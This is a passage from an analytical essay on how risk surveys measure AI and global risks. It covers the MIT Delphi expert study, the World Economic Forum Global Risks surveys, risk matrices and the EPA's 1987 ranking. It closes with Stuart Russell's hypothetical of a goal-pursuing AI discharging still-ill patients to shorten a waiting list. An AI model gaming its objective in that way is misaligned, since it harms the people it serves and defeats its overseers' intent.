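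These polls are least suited to estimating the size of a risk, even when they ask about something that has already happened. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios noted that the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller, according to research. Both can be true, because many people may know the same worker who lost a job. If each respondent knows 100 people, and 0.3% of people, distributed at random, have lost their jobs to AI, about 26% of respondents will know at least one of them.

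## The MIT Delphi study: probability, severity and concern from one panel

Specialists may estimate the size of a risk better than the public, provided the question specifies exactly what to estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study mentioned earlier, researchers asked a panel of experts such a question about 24 AI risks. They also asked them which risks concerned them most, so readers can compare the two sets of answers.

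### One panel, two questions

The researchers, mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, published the study in June 2026. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They gave their first answers in September 2025. In two further rounds, in October and November, they saw other experts' comments and charts of the group's answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

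The experts estimated harm only for risks they said they knew about, on average more than eight of the 24. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the largest group, with 163 experts, and environmental harm the smallest, with 34. For each risk, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group at MIT, the survey asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Experts spread 100 points over five levels. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

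| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

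The other eight kinds include loss of privacy, damage to democratic norms and environmental damage. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level.

Each expert did this twice, once for each scenario. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

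The question therefore specified the period, the conditions and, roughly, the event. The answers also approximate the curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended, because adding the points from the highest level down gives the chance of harm at or above each level.

The concern item was much shorter. All the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". They were not told to assume business as usual or any other scenario.

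### Two rankings from the same experts

To rank the risks by severity, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, using the experts' points as weights. The table covers every risk in the top five for mean severity or concern. A dash means the paper gives the figure only in a chart.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Share of experts choosing it as a top concern |
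|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside top five | – | – | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Outside top five | – | – | 21.6% |

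Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities rank near the top for both severity and concern. Competitive dynamics, meaning an AI race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, ranks near the top only for severity. Among risks to public knowledge, false information spread inadvertently by AI systems ranks fifth for severity, while deliberate disinformation ranks third for concern.

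Some of these differences may be noise. The top five severity scores are within 0.05 of each other, and only four or five people separate second place from fifth on the concern item. The most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random. An expert worried about AI's effect on the truth had at least three overlapping entries to choose from, which may have split the vote.

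Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity, a difference that noise is less likely to explain. This category includes people becoming emotionally dependent on AI or trusting it in a medical emergency. The researchers suggested two explanations, salience and gaps in the severity scale.

Salience could help explain why overreliance ranked so high as a concern. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, but the other 161 could still pick it as a top concern, perhaps because of news stories about people's attachments to chatbots. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could test this by counting only the concern votes of those 111. If overreliance ranked just as high among them, the difference between the groups would not explain its rank.

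The evidence that the scale has gaps is stronger. The study's definition of overreliance mentions loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, but neither is among the ten kinds of harm on the scale. An expert who feared that people would stop thinking for themselves would have had to express this as deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy, or leave it out.

The experts' written comments also show that they used different criteria to choose their top concerns, just as the invented respondents to the hospital question did. One chose risks that were "already materialising". Another considered both probability and magnitude of harm. A third chose loss of human agency because they expected it to be "highly neglected" over the next five years, when there might still be a chance to avoid the worst outcomes. A fourth chose privacy and security because failures there make many other harms possible.

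A fifth expert, who did name overreliance, had deliberately left out risks that were highly probable but likely to be mitigated soon. This expert chose overreliance partly because it would be hard to reverse once institutions depended on it. For this person at least, concern partly reflected low tractability. The researchers selected the published comments for variety and clarity as well as representativeness, so the comments don't show how common each criterion was.

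Despite this, the team's website treats the concern item as a measure of priority. According to MIT's *Delphi findings*, the chart of the answers shows which risks the experts "identified as important or high-priority", although the question was not about importance or priority.

### What an average of severity levels hides

Suppose experts give all 100 points to "substantial" for one risk. For another, they give 50 points to "negligible" and 50 to "catastrophic". Both risks have a mean severity of 3. For physical harm, the first rating means fewer than 100 casualties, and the second means a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. The second risk's expected deaths are at least 500,000, more than 5,000 times the highest possible toll from the first.

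The average hides this because the levels are ordinal and the gaps between them are very large. Each level of financial loss except the lowest and highest covers a hundredfold range, so moving up one level multiplies the loss by about 100 but adds only 1 to the score. Averaging the levels is therefore rather like averaging the number of zeros in each loss. A $1,000 loss has three zeros and a $100 billion loss has eleven, so an even chance of either averages seven zeros, or $10 million, although the expected loss is $50 billion.

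Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, for example, both averaged 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. If a catastrophe would be equally bad in both cases, dangerous capabilities has roughly 30% more expected harm, because nearly all of that harm comes from catastrophes. Competitive dynamics had the same average because the experts gave it a higher chance of less severe harm.

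The 95% confidence intervals for these two probabilities overlap (16.9–26.4% and 12.0–21.6%), so the experts' real views may be closer together than the estimates suggest. The contrast between dangerous capabilities and false information is clearer. Their mean severity differs by only 0.05, but the estimated chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

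Mean severity also differs from severity in the usual sense of how bad an event would be if it happened, because experts had already taken probability into account when they spread their points. One expert wrote that the probability of AI welfare being a non-issue was above 99.999%, but that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming ever. Somebody with these beliefs would presumably put nearly all their points on "negligible", giving a mean severity close to 1 for what might be the worst outcome on the list.

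The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and experts found it hard to adapt the human rights column. The researchers therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart, plots each risk's mean severity against the "likelihood" that it causes substantial harm or worse. In the example that accompanies the chart, the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives a mean severity of 2.55 and a likelihood of 50%.

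Both figures come from the same five numbers. Mean severity can also be calculated by starting at 1 and adding the chance of reaching each higher level:

1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55

The 0.50 in this sum is also the "likelihood" on the other axis, so a risk that scores high on one axis will tend to score high on the other. This happens even though experts never separately rated how likely an event was and how bad it would be. Charts that combine separate ratings of likelihood and impact avoid this overlap but have other problems.

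The researchers published the probabilities for each level, which are more informative than their average, but these are also averages across experts. If 84 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, an average of 21% could mean that they all gave "catastrophic" about 21 points, or that 18 of them gave it 100 and the rest gave it none. The researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give this level. *Delphi findings* makes the averages harder to interpret by describing the bars in one chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Experts didn't have to choose a single level, so a bar of 21% doesn't mean that 21% of them expect a catastrophe.

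### A million deaths or $100 billion

In the study's best-known result, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, though many readers will assume the word means only mass death.

The two thresholds differ greatly in severity. Treating a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally bad values a life at $100,000. A regulator who would spend $10 million to prevent one death would equate that loss with 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both $100 billion in fraud and human extinction.

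Some experts thought losses from AI had already passed the financial threshold. One wrote that AI-assisted scams cost more than the "catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. Another made a similar claim about cyberattacks that use AI. If they are right, catastrophe from these risks is close to certain on this scale, even if no one dies. During pilot testing, the researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because existing damage exceeded the lower figure. This left a gap in the scale, and one expert asked which level to choose for losses between the two amounts.

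The same expert pointed out that if AI put a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion between them. Because the scale counts losses without subtracting gains, that would be classed as a catastrophe even if everyone else became much richer and the engineers all found better jobs afterwards.

Counting ten kinds of harm also raises the probabilities. If a risk had a 1% chance of reaching the catastrophic level for each kind, and these chances were independent, it would have a nearly 10% chance of reaching that level for at least one. The real increase would be smaller, because a disaster that kills a million people would probably cause huge financial losses too. Even so, a risk that could do harm in many ways has more chances to count as catastrophic than one that could only kill people.

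The risks on the list also overlap. If a company rushes to release an AI model and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon, an expert could count the resulting deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of any harm, reasoning that other risks on the list already cover its consequences. These two experts may have disagreed only about where to count the harms, not about how dangerous AI is.

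The 18 probabilities therefore can't simply be combined. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. The researchers did not ask for this overall probability, and they warn against reading the result as a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

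The MIT team's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and says that most established frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", citing guidelines for dams. A 10% chance that a dam kills a million people would certainly be intolerable, but people already live with some risks that cost $100 billion over five years. Whether the AI figures are tolerable depends on which kind of harm the experts had in mind, which the points don't show.

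### Why the forecasting tournaments got lower numbers

According to the Delphi paper, forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The paper's own figure of 10% looks about 30 to 1,000 times higher, but Karger and colleagues, who ran one of the tournaments, defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold.

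This difference alone could account for the whole gap. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster a tenth as likely, a 10% chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.01% chance of 800 million. If each tenfold increase makes it a third as likely, the chance is about 0.4%. The assumptions are only illustrative, but these results roughly match the tournaments' lowest and highest estimates. The gap may also be smaller than this comparison implies, because many of the Delphi experts may have been thinking of financial losses and may well put the chance of a million deaths below 10%.

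The two groups could therefore have similar beliefs, but they probably don't agree completely. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks in their own field. Only 163 of the 272 came from the 826 people the team invited directly or through other participants' nominations, so the other 109 probably volunteered or came through professional networks.

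The paper describes its results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test for such large probabilities, because an estimate of 20% is within an order of magnitude of anything from 2% to 100%. The platform question the paper cites also used different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. A disaster that killed 5,000 people would meet the first threshold but would be only "severe" in the Delphi study.

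News coverage can make such comparisons more confusing. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the 10% figure and then, as background, an earlier tournament's estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, but a reader could easily conclude that the Delphi experts were about three times as pessimistic. The 3% was also the median for the tournament's AI experts, and the median for its forecasters was much lower.

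### Harm from AI, or harm that involves AI

In a comment on a post by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum user Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would change little, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only have become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything.

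Suppose the chance of $100 billion in damage from cyberattacks would be 30% without AI and is 35% now that nearly every attacker uses it. An expert asked about cyberattacks that use AI could reasonably answer 35%, since AI will have been involved in the damage. Another could answer 5%, since that is the difference AI makes. The 5% figure is more useful for deciding how much to spend on AI safety, while the 35% figure may be more useful for buying insurance.

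The survey asked how likely harm was "to occur from" each risk, which suggests that AI must contribute to the harm but gives no baseline for comparison. One expert raised this during the study, asking whether harm was absolute or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and sometimes die. Whether the formula causes deaths depends on what doctors would use instead. If the alternative is a blood test that the patients' insurance doesn't cover, they might do no better without the formula.

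Other comments suggest that Grilo's worry is justified for at least some answers. To explain the severity of losing a shared reality, one expert cited the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID pandemic. AI-generated propaganda may have made some of these worse, but most of the harm would surely have happened without it. Another expert observed that environmental damage was already severe before AI added to it. If the 34 experts who could rate environmental harm were partly thinking of climate change in general, that would help explain why it was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations.

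Grilo's comment is a question and doesn't show that the probabilities are too high. Researchers could test it by asking each expert for the probability of a given level of cybercrime losses, first with AI developing as it is likely to and then assuming AI stops improving today. The difference would estimate how much further progress in AI adds to the probability.

### Why the drop between scenarios isn't tractability

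With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. These reductions don't necessarily mean that effort would achieve the most on these risks.

The researchers give three possible reasons for the larger drops. Experts may think these risks are more tractable, mitigations may already be under way, or the risks may have had further to fall, since a risk that starts at 8% can't drop by 10 points. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

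Dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a cut of about 44%, while competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, a cut of about 58%. The two look equally responsive in percentage points, but competitive dynamics looks considerably more responsive in proportion. Power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%, a cut of about 39%.

To judge tractability, a funder needs to know both the proportional cut and how much extra effort produces it, but the scenario did not specify the effort. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would mean little even to experts. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

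The experts' comments describe very different policies. For dangerous capabilities, one expert assumed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. For misaligned AI, another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. For loss of human agency, a third imagined labels showing where content comes from and screens that offer users a choice of products. Slowing AI progress could cost vastly more than adding labels, so a larger drop in risk wouldn't by itself make it a better use of the next million dollars. One expert objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety and that AI needs a similar approach.

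Some of the drop may also reflect a habit of moving a similar number of points down the scale each time experts saw the word "mitigations". Mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks. These range from toxic content to autonomous weapons, and it would be surprising if ordinary policies worked about equally well on all of them, though the averaging of levels may hide some of the variation. One expert noticed that their own estimates for overreliance had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much "cognitive bias" there was in choosing such a round number.

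The paper says that the study "leaves this tractability untouched", because it never asked which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. The public summary is less precise. It introduces a set of quotations as "Expert views on the tractability of the most severe harms", but one of them, that cyberattacks will be "a permanent fixture", is about whether the risk will disappear. A permanent risk can still be reduced, as better locks prevent many burglaries.

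The researchers recommend a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable possible mitigations are, which a few other surveys have asked about directly. They point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate may call for a different response, such as restricting the technology or helping society adapt, while a moderate risk may be very easy to fix.

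## The World Economic Forum survey: ranking risks without asking their likelihood

The experts in the MIT study gave a probability for each level of harm. In its much older survey, the World Economic Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately, but it now asks for a single rating of "likely impact". The survey's rankings, including the rank of AI, therefore depend on how respondents interpret that phrase.

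### How the questions changed

The Forum has based its annual risk report on the Global Risks Perception Survey since 2006. Respondents come from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. For *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), they rated 30 risks on two scales from 1 to 5. They rated how likely each risk was to occur in the next ten years, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and how severe its global impact would be "if it were to occur", from "minimal" to "catastrophic". The Forum then averaged the ratings on each scale.

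The survey asked respondents to rate each risk's impact "if it were to occur", which meant leaving probability out of that rating. The scales were still ordinal, and "very likely" could mean 60% to one person and 95% to another.

*The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) used the same two questions for 35 risks and added further questions. Respondents ranked the three risks they found most concerning for the world. They named three "blind spots", where the global response fell short of the potential impact, and three "opportunities", where a coordinated response had the most potential to prevent or reduce harm. The survey therefore covered likelihood, impact, concern, and something close to neglectedness and tractability.

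Concern did not simply follow likelihood and impact. Erosion of social cohesion ranked fourth for concern but was outside the top ten for both likelihood and impact. Six risks, including extreme weather and biodiversity loss, were in both top tens, so any formula that rewards higher average ratings for likelihood and impact would put social cohesion seventh at best. Respondents may have been thinking of something else, such as how the erosion of social cohesion affects other risks. The counting method could also explain the difference, because a minority with strong feelings can greatly raise a risk's rank when everyone picks only three.

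*The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped the likelihood rating. Respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by how much damage they could do worldwide within ten years. They also said when they expected risks to become a critical threat, but those dates don't show how likely they thought the threats were.

The World Economic Forum wrote in the preface that it had revised the survey "to gather new and broader insights". In the technical notes, it explained that it had replaced the impact rating with a ranking so that respondents could answer "with more confidence". It gave no reason in either place for dropping likelihood.

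A year later the Forum went back to ratings. For the *Global Risks Report 2023*, it asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The Forum said it wanted to gather "more granular perceptions of risk" and to use new approaches to risk management. The technical notes do not explain what "likely" adds to "impact".

*The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses the same question for 33 risks. A separate question asks respondents to select the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". This question addresses likelihood, but respondents choose only one risk, and only for that year.

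### What "likely impact" can mean

Suppose a nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of starting in the next two years and would kill 10 million people, while heatwaves are certain to kill 50,000 over the same period. A respondent who takes "likely impact" to mean severity if the event happens will rate the war as 200 times worse. One who takes it to mean expected harm will compare 10,000 expected deaths from the war with 50,000 from heatwaves, and put the heatwaves first. A third might give nuclear war the lowest score, reasoning that its most likely impact is none because it probably won't happen.

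The World Economic Forum doesn't make clear whether respondents should allow for probability when they rate a risk's severity. According to its notes on the 2026 survey, "severity" should take account of the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale. The word "severity" suggests that respondents should assume the event happens. But the survey asks about two periods, which suggests that they should allow for probability, since the length of the period affects the chance of an earthquake much more than the damage it would do.

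The results suggest that many respondents do allow for probability. The table shows six risks from the 2026 report.

| Risk | Chosen as most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 18% | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27th | 22nd |
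| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |
| Online harms | Under 1% | 12th | 18th |

In the two-year ranking, online harms place 16 spots above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which rank 28th. Few people can believe that online abuse would do more damage than a nuclear attack. When the Forum asked about impact "if it were to occur", weapons of mass destruction ranked second in the 2020 edition and third in the 2021 edition, but they were outside the top ten for likelihood in both. The respondents and categories have changed since then, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the simplest explanation for the fall to 28th is that respondents now rank the weapons lower because they think their use is improbable.

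Some respondents may still assume that the event happens. The published score would then be an average of answers to two different questions.

The Forum also describes the severity scores as priorities. Its 2026 report has a section headed "Environmental concerns are being deprioritized" and calls environmental risks "the top priorities over the next decade". But the Forum asked respondents how large the impact of each risk would be, not which risks should be addressed first.

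### Where AI ranks

Respondents ranked AI eighth among the most likely crises of 2026, 30th for severity over two years and fifth for severity over ten. No other risk rose as many places between the two severity rankings. The Forum collected the answers in August and September 2025, so they don't reflect later developments in AI.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI risks may rank low over two years because respondents see them as still relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation is plausible, since somebody worried about deepfakes in an election could have expressed this under misinformation, which ranked second. But the categories also overlap in the ten-year ranking, so overlap can explain the rise to fifth only if respondents expect more of the later harm from AI to fall outside the other categories.

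Respondents who score AI risks higher over ten years than over two may expect harmful events to become more probable, or more powerful systems to do more damage. Or they may only be allowing for the longer period. If an event has a steady 1% chance of happening each year, its expected harm is nearly five times as high over ten years as over two, even though neither its annual probability nor the damage it would do has increased. The Forum nevertheless interprets higher ten-year scores as a sign that respondents expect technological risks to "worsen in severity".

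A risk's rank can also change because other risks' scores change. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes trade wars and sanctions, drops from first to 19th, but respondents may not expect it to become less harmful. They may just expect other risks to grow more. AI's rise is at least partly due to its own severity score, which had one of the largest increases.

Work on AI may need to start soon even if AI ranks low as a two-year risk. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate and the danger it addresses is eight years away, negotiators have to start within two years.

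AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th over a two-year period that includes most of 2026. The rankings can differ this much because the crisis question counts only first choices, while the severity score averages everyone's ratings. Suppose four out of 100 respondents think AI is the most likely crisis and rate its severity 7, and the other 96 rate it 3. AI gets 4% of the votes, enough for eighth place, but its average severity is only 3.16. A risk that everyone rates 4 would have a higher average and might get no votes.

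Unlike the MIT experts, respondents could rate every risk, whether or not they knew much about it. In the 2026 survey, 38% of respondents came from business and 24% from academia. The World Economic Forum took a simple average of all respondents' scores.

In 2022, no technological risk ranked among the most severe over the next ten years, which the World Economic Forum called "a possible blind spot in risk perceptions". Yet most respondents to the same survey thought that international efforts to reduce the risks of AI had not started or were at an early stage. They may have thought AI was neglected without thinking it especially dangerous. AI's rise to fifth place by 2026 may reflect greater fear of the technology, but the Forum had also begun asking about likely impact instead of potential damage and shortened the list from 37 risks to 33.

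### What the pandemic did to the ratings

The Forum asked the same pair of questions shortly before COVID-19 appeared and again during the pandemic. Respondents to the 2020 edition, surveyed in September and October 2019, ranked infectious diseases tenth of 30 risks for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. Respondents to the 2021 edition, surveyed in the same months of 2020, ranked them first of 35 for impact and fourth for likelihood.

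Secondary accounts of these ranks conflict. Heires (2021), in *World Economic Forum: Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many*, describes the tenth place in 2020 as a rank for likelihood, but StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* correctly describes it as a rank for impact.

The rise in likelihood makes sense because a pandemic was already happening, though fourth place looks low. A respondent who counted COVID-19 should have given the highest possible score, so many respondents were probably thinking of another pandemic.

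The World Economic Forum told respondents to assume, when rating impact, that the event occurs, so the arrival of a pandemic should have changed their ratings only if they learned something about its impact. They did learn a lot. By the time the Forum published the 2021 report, COVID-19 had killed more than two million people, and economists expected world output to have shrunk by 4.4% in 2020, compared with 0.1% in the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Anyone who had assumed that governments would contain a new virus had good reason to raise their rating.

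The Forum's 2006 report had already warned of a "lethal flu" that spread through global travel and disrupted trade. The underlying danger of a serious pandemic probably changed little between the autumns of 2019 and 2020, but people learned far more about it and it became far more salient. In the Forum's separate survey of business leaders, carried out in the first half of 2020, infectious disease rose 28 places to second, according to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020).

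What respondents learn from an outbreak should last longer than its salience, so rankings in the years afterwards can help to separate the two. In 2015, in the wake of the Ebola epidemic, infectious diseases ranked second for impact. They were out of the top five a year later and had fallen to tenth by the 2020 edition. The world had not solved the problem, since the 2020 edition cites an index that found no country prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. Fading salience is therefore the more likely explanation for the fall, though other risks may also have overtaken disease because they seemed to be getting worse.

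The 2026 ranks of 27th and 22nd are much harder to interpret. They may be another case of fading salience, but vaccine technology has also improved, which may have reduced the danger. Or respondents may think a new pandemic would be as terrible as the last one but is unlikely to start within two years. If the Forum still asked about impact "if it were to occur", readers could rule out this last explanation.

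Environmental risks raise the same problem, as all of them had lower two-year severity scores in 2026 than in 2025. Ecosystem collapse can hardly have become less destructive in a year, so respondents may have thought it less likely in the short term or been preoccupied with wars and tariffs.

### Charts of likelihood against impact

Up to 2021, the Forum plotted each risk's average likelihood rating along the bottom of a chart and its average impact rating up the side. Risks near the top right corner looked the most pressing. The chart resembles a *risk matrix*, a grid that many organisations use to set priorities. Assessors choose one band for how often something happens and another for how bad it is, and the cell where the two bands meet gives the priority, often shown in traffic-light colours.

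Many people believe that these colours reflect an underlying numerical ranking, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that the colours can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week.

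Both leaks arguably fall into the highest frequency band, which has no upper limit. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the first leak gets a medium priority. The ten-pound spill has marginal or even critical severity, so the second gets a high priority. But at five ounces an hour, the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix gives the larger problem the lower priority because it treats 840 spills a week and one spill a week as equally frequent.

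Cox also found that matrices can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for loss, divided at $50 million. A 60% chance of losing $10 million is high in probability and low in loss, so it gets a medium rating. A 40% chance of losing $40 million is low in both, so it gets a low rating, although its expected loss is $16 million, compared with $6 million for the first risk. Many global risks follow this pattern, since small floods and outbreaks are much more common than enormous ones.

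The Forum's chart had no coloured cells, so readers had to combine likelihood and impact by eye. But the ratings behind it had the same weakness as the bands in a matrix, because "catastrophic" had no upper limit.

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, arguing that they promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and help keep a risk workshop on track. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to the critics, he agrees with most of their findings but objects that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it doesn't show how it performs in practice.

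This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a meeting, where an engineer can point out that the small leak never stops. Even there, Wolters Kluwer argues, people would do better to map possible accidents and check their safety controls than to debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. The Forum's respondents fill in a questionnaire, so any discussion has to happen later, among readers. The old chart suited that discussion quite well, because readers could see that respondents thought weapons of mass destruction devastating but comparatively unlikely, and could dispute either judgement.

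The Forum may have dropped likelihood partly because of the criticism of risk matrices, though it never gave this as a reason. If so, the change hid the problem without solving it. Cox's examples are an argument against crude bands and careless ways of combining them, not against asking how probable something is. Krisper recommends replacing the bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The Forum instead increased the number of bands from five to seven and left respondents to combine likelihood and impact in their heads, if they consider likelihood at all. Anyone who distrusted the 2021 chart could use the separate lists for likelihood and impact, but the 2026 severity ranking has no such lists.

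## Surveys that ask where effort would help

If the Forum brought back its separate lists for likelihood and impact, readers would know how large respondents thought each risk was, but not whether more money or attention would reduce it. A few surveys have asked experts that second question. An American government study from the 1980s deliberately left it out, and four years later officials were still debating how far such rankings should guide the country's priorities.

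### Ranking problems by the risk that remains

In the mid-1980s, leaders of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know which of the kinds of pollution it dealt with did the most harm. About 75 EPA managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems, including radon gas in homes, pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. EPA published the comparison as *Unfinished Business* (1987), an overview with four technical reports.

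Each technical report covered one kind of harm, either cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, or damage to things like buildings and crops. The staff ranked the problems separately for each kind, using data where they had them and their own judgement elsewhere. For cancer, indoor radon and chemicals in the workplace tied for first, and abandoned waste sites came eighth. The staff did not try to merge the four lists, which would have meant deciding how many cases of cancer are as bad as a dead lake.

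They ranked the problems by remaining risk, meaning the harm that still occurred under existing controls. They ignored what it would cost to reduce each risk, whether anyone knew how to do it, and whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, a quality that Slovic and his colleagues had linked to dread.

The rankings did not match the agency's spending. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the officials considered some problems, including hazardous waste sites, relatively low in risk, but these received extensive public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the officials considered riskier, received far less.

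The spending was closer to public opinion. In polls from the time, people were highly concerned about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, moderately concerned about pesticides, and not very concerned about indoor air pollution or global warming.

The EPA pointed out that some problems may have ranked low because it was already working on them, so the ranking doesn't by itself show that the agency should have moved money from waste sites to indoor air. Suppose an agency's inspections cut deaths from leaking waste from 1,000 a year to 10, while it spends nothing on a natural hazard that kills 200 people a year and that nobody knows how to reduce. The natural hazard has the larger remaining risk, but moving the inspection budget to it would cause up to 990 more deaths a year and prevent none.

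Radon is a more encouraging case, because a pipe and a fan under the floor can remove most of the gas from a house at moderate cost. The EPA's ranking couldn't show this because it treated radon the same way as global warming, which is far harder to reduce.

The agency also had less choice over its priorities than a comparison with its spending suggests. GAO notes that the agency's powers come from about a dozen laws with different philosophies and standards, which give it little freedom to set priorities by risk. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) adds political pressure, bureaucratic tendencies and poor data to the obstacles.

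The agency's head, William Reilly, later asked a panel of outside scientists to review the study. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended that the agency direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing risk. These opportunities may not involve the largest risks, so the agency would need information that the 1987 rankings did not contain. A few months later EPA Journal (1991), the agency's magazine, asked whether comparisons of risk should set the nation's environmental priorities and whether the science was good enough.

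Some people also used the 1987 study to argue for cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections. The study showed that spending did not match risk, but it did not estimate the cost or benefit of any protection.

### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

The AI Impacts surveys did ask about the value of effort on one technical problem, described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that a highly capable AI system could be dangerous without malice, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that pursues a goal will often push to an extreme anything the goal leaves out. For example, a system whose only goal is to shorten a hospital's waiting list might discharge patients who are still ill.

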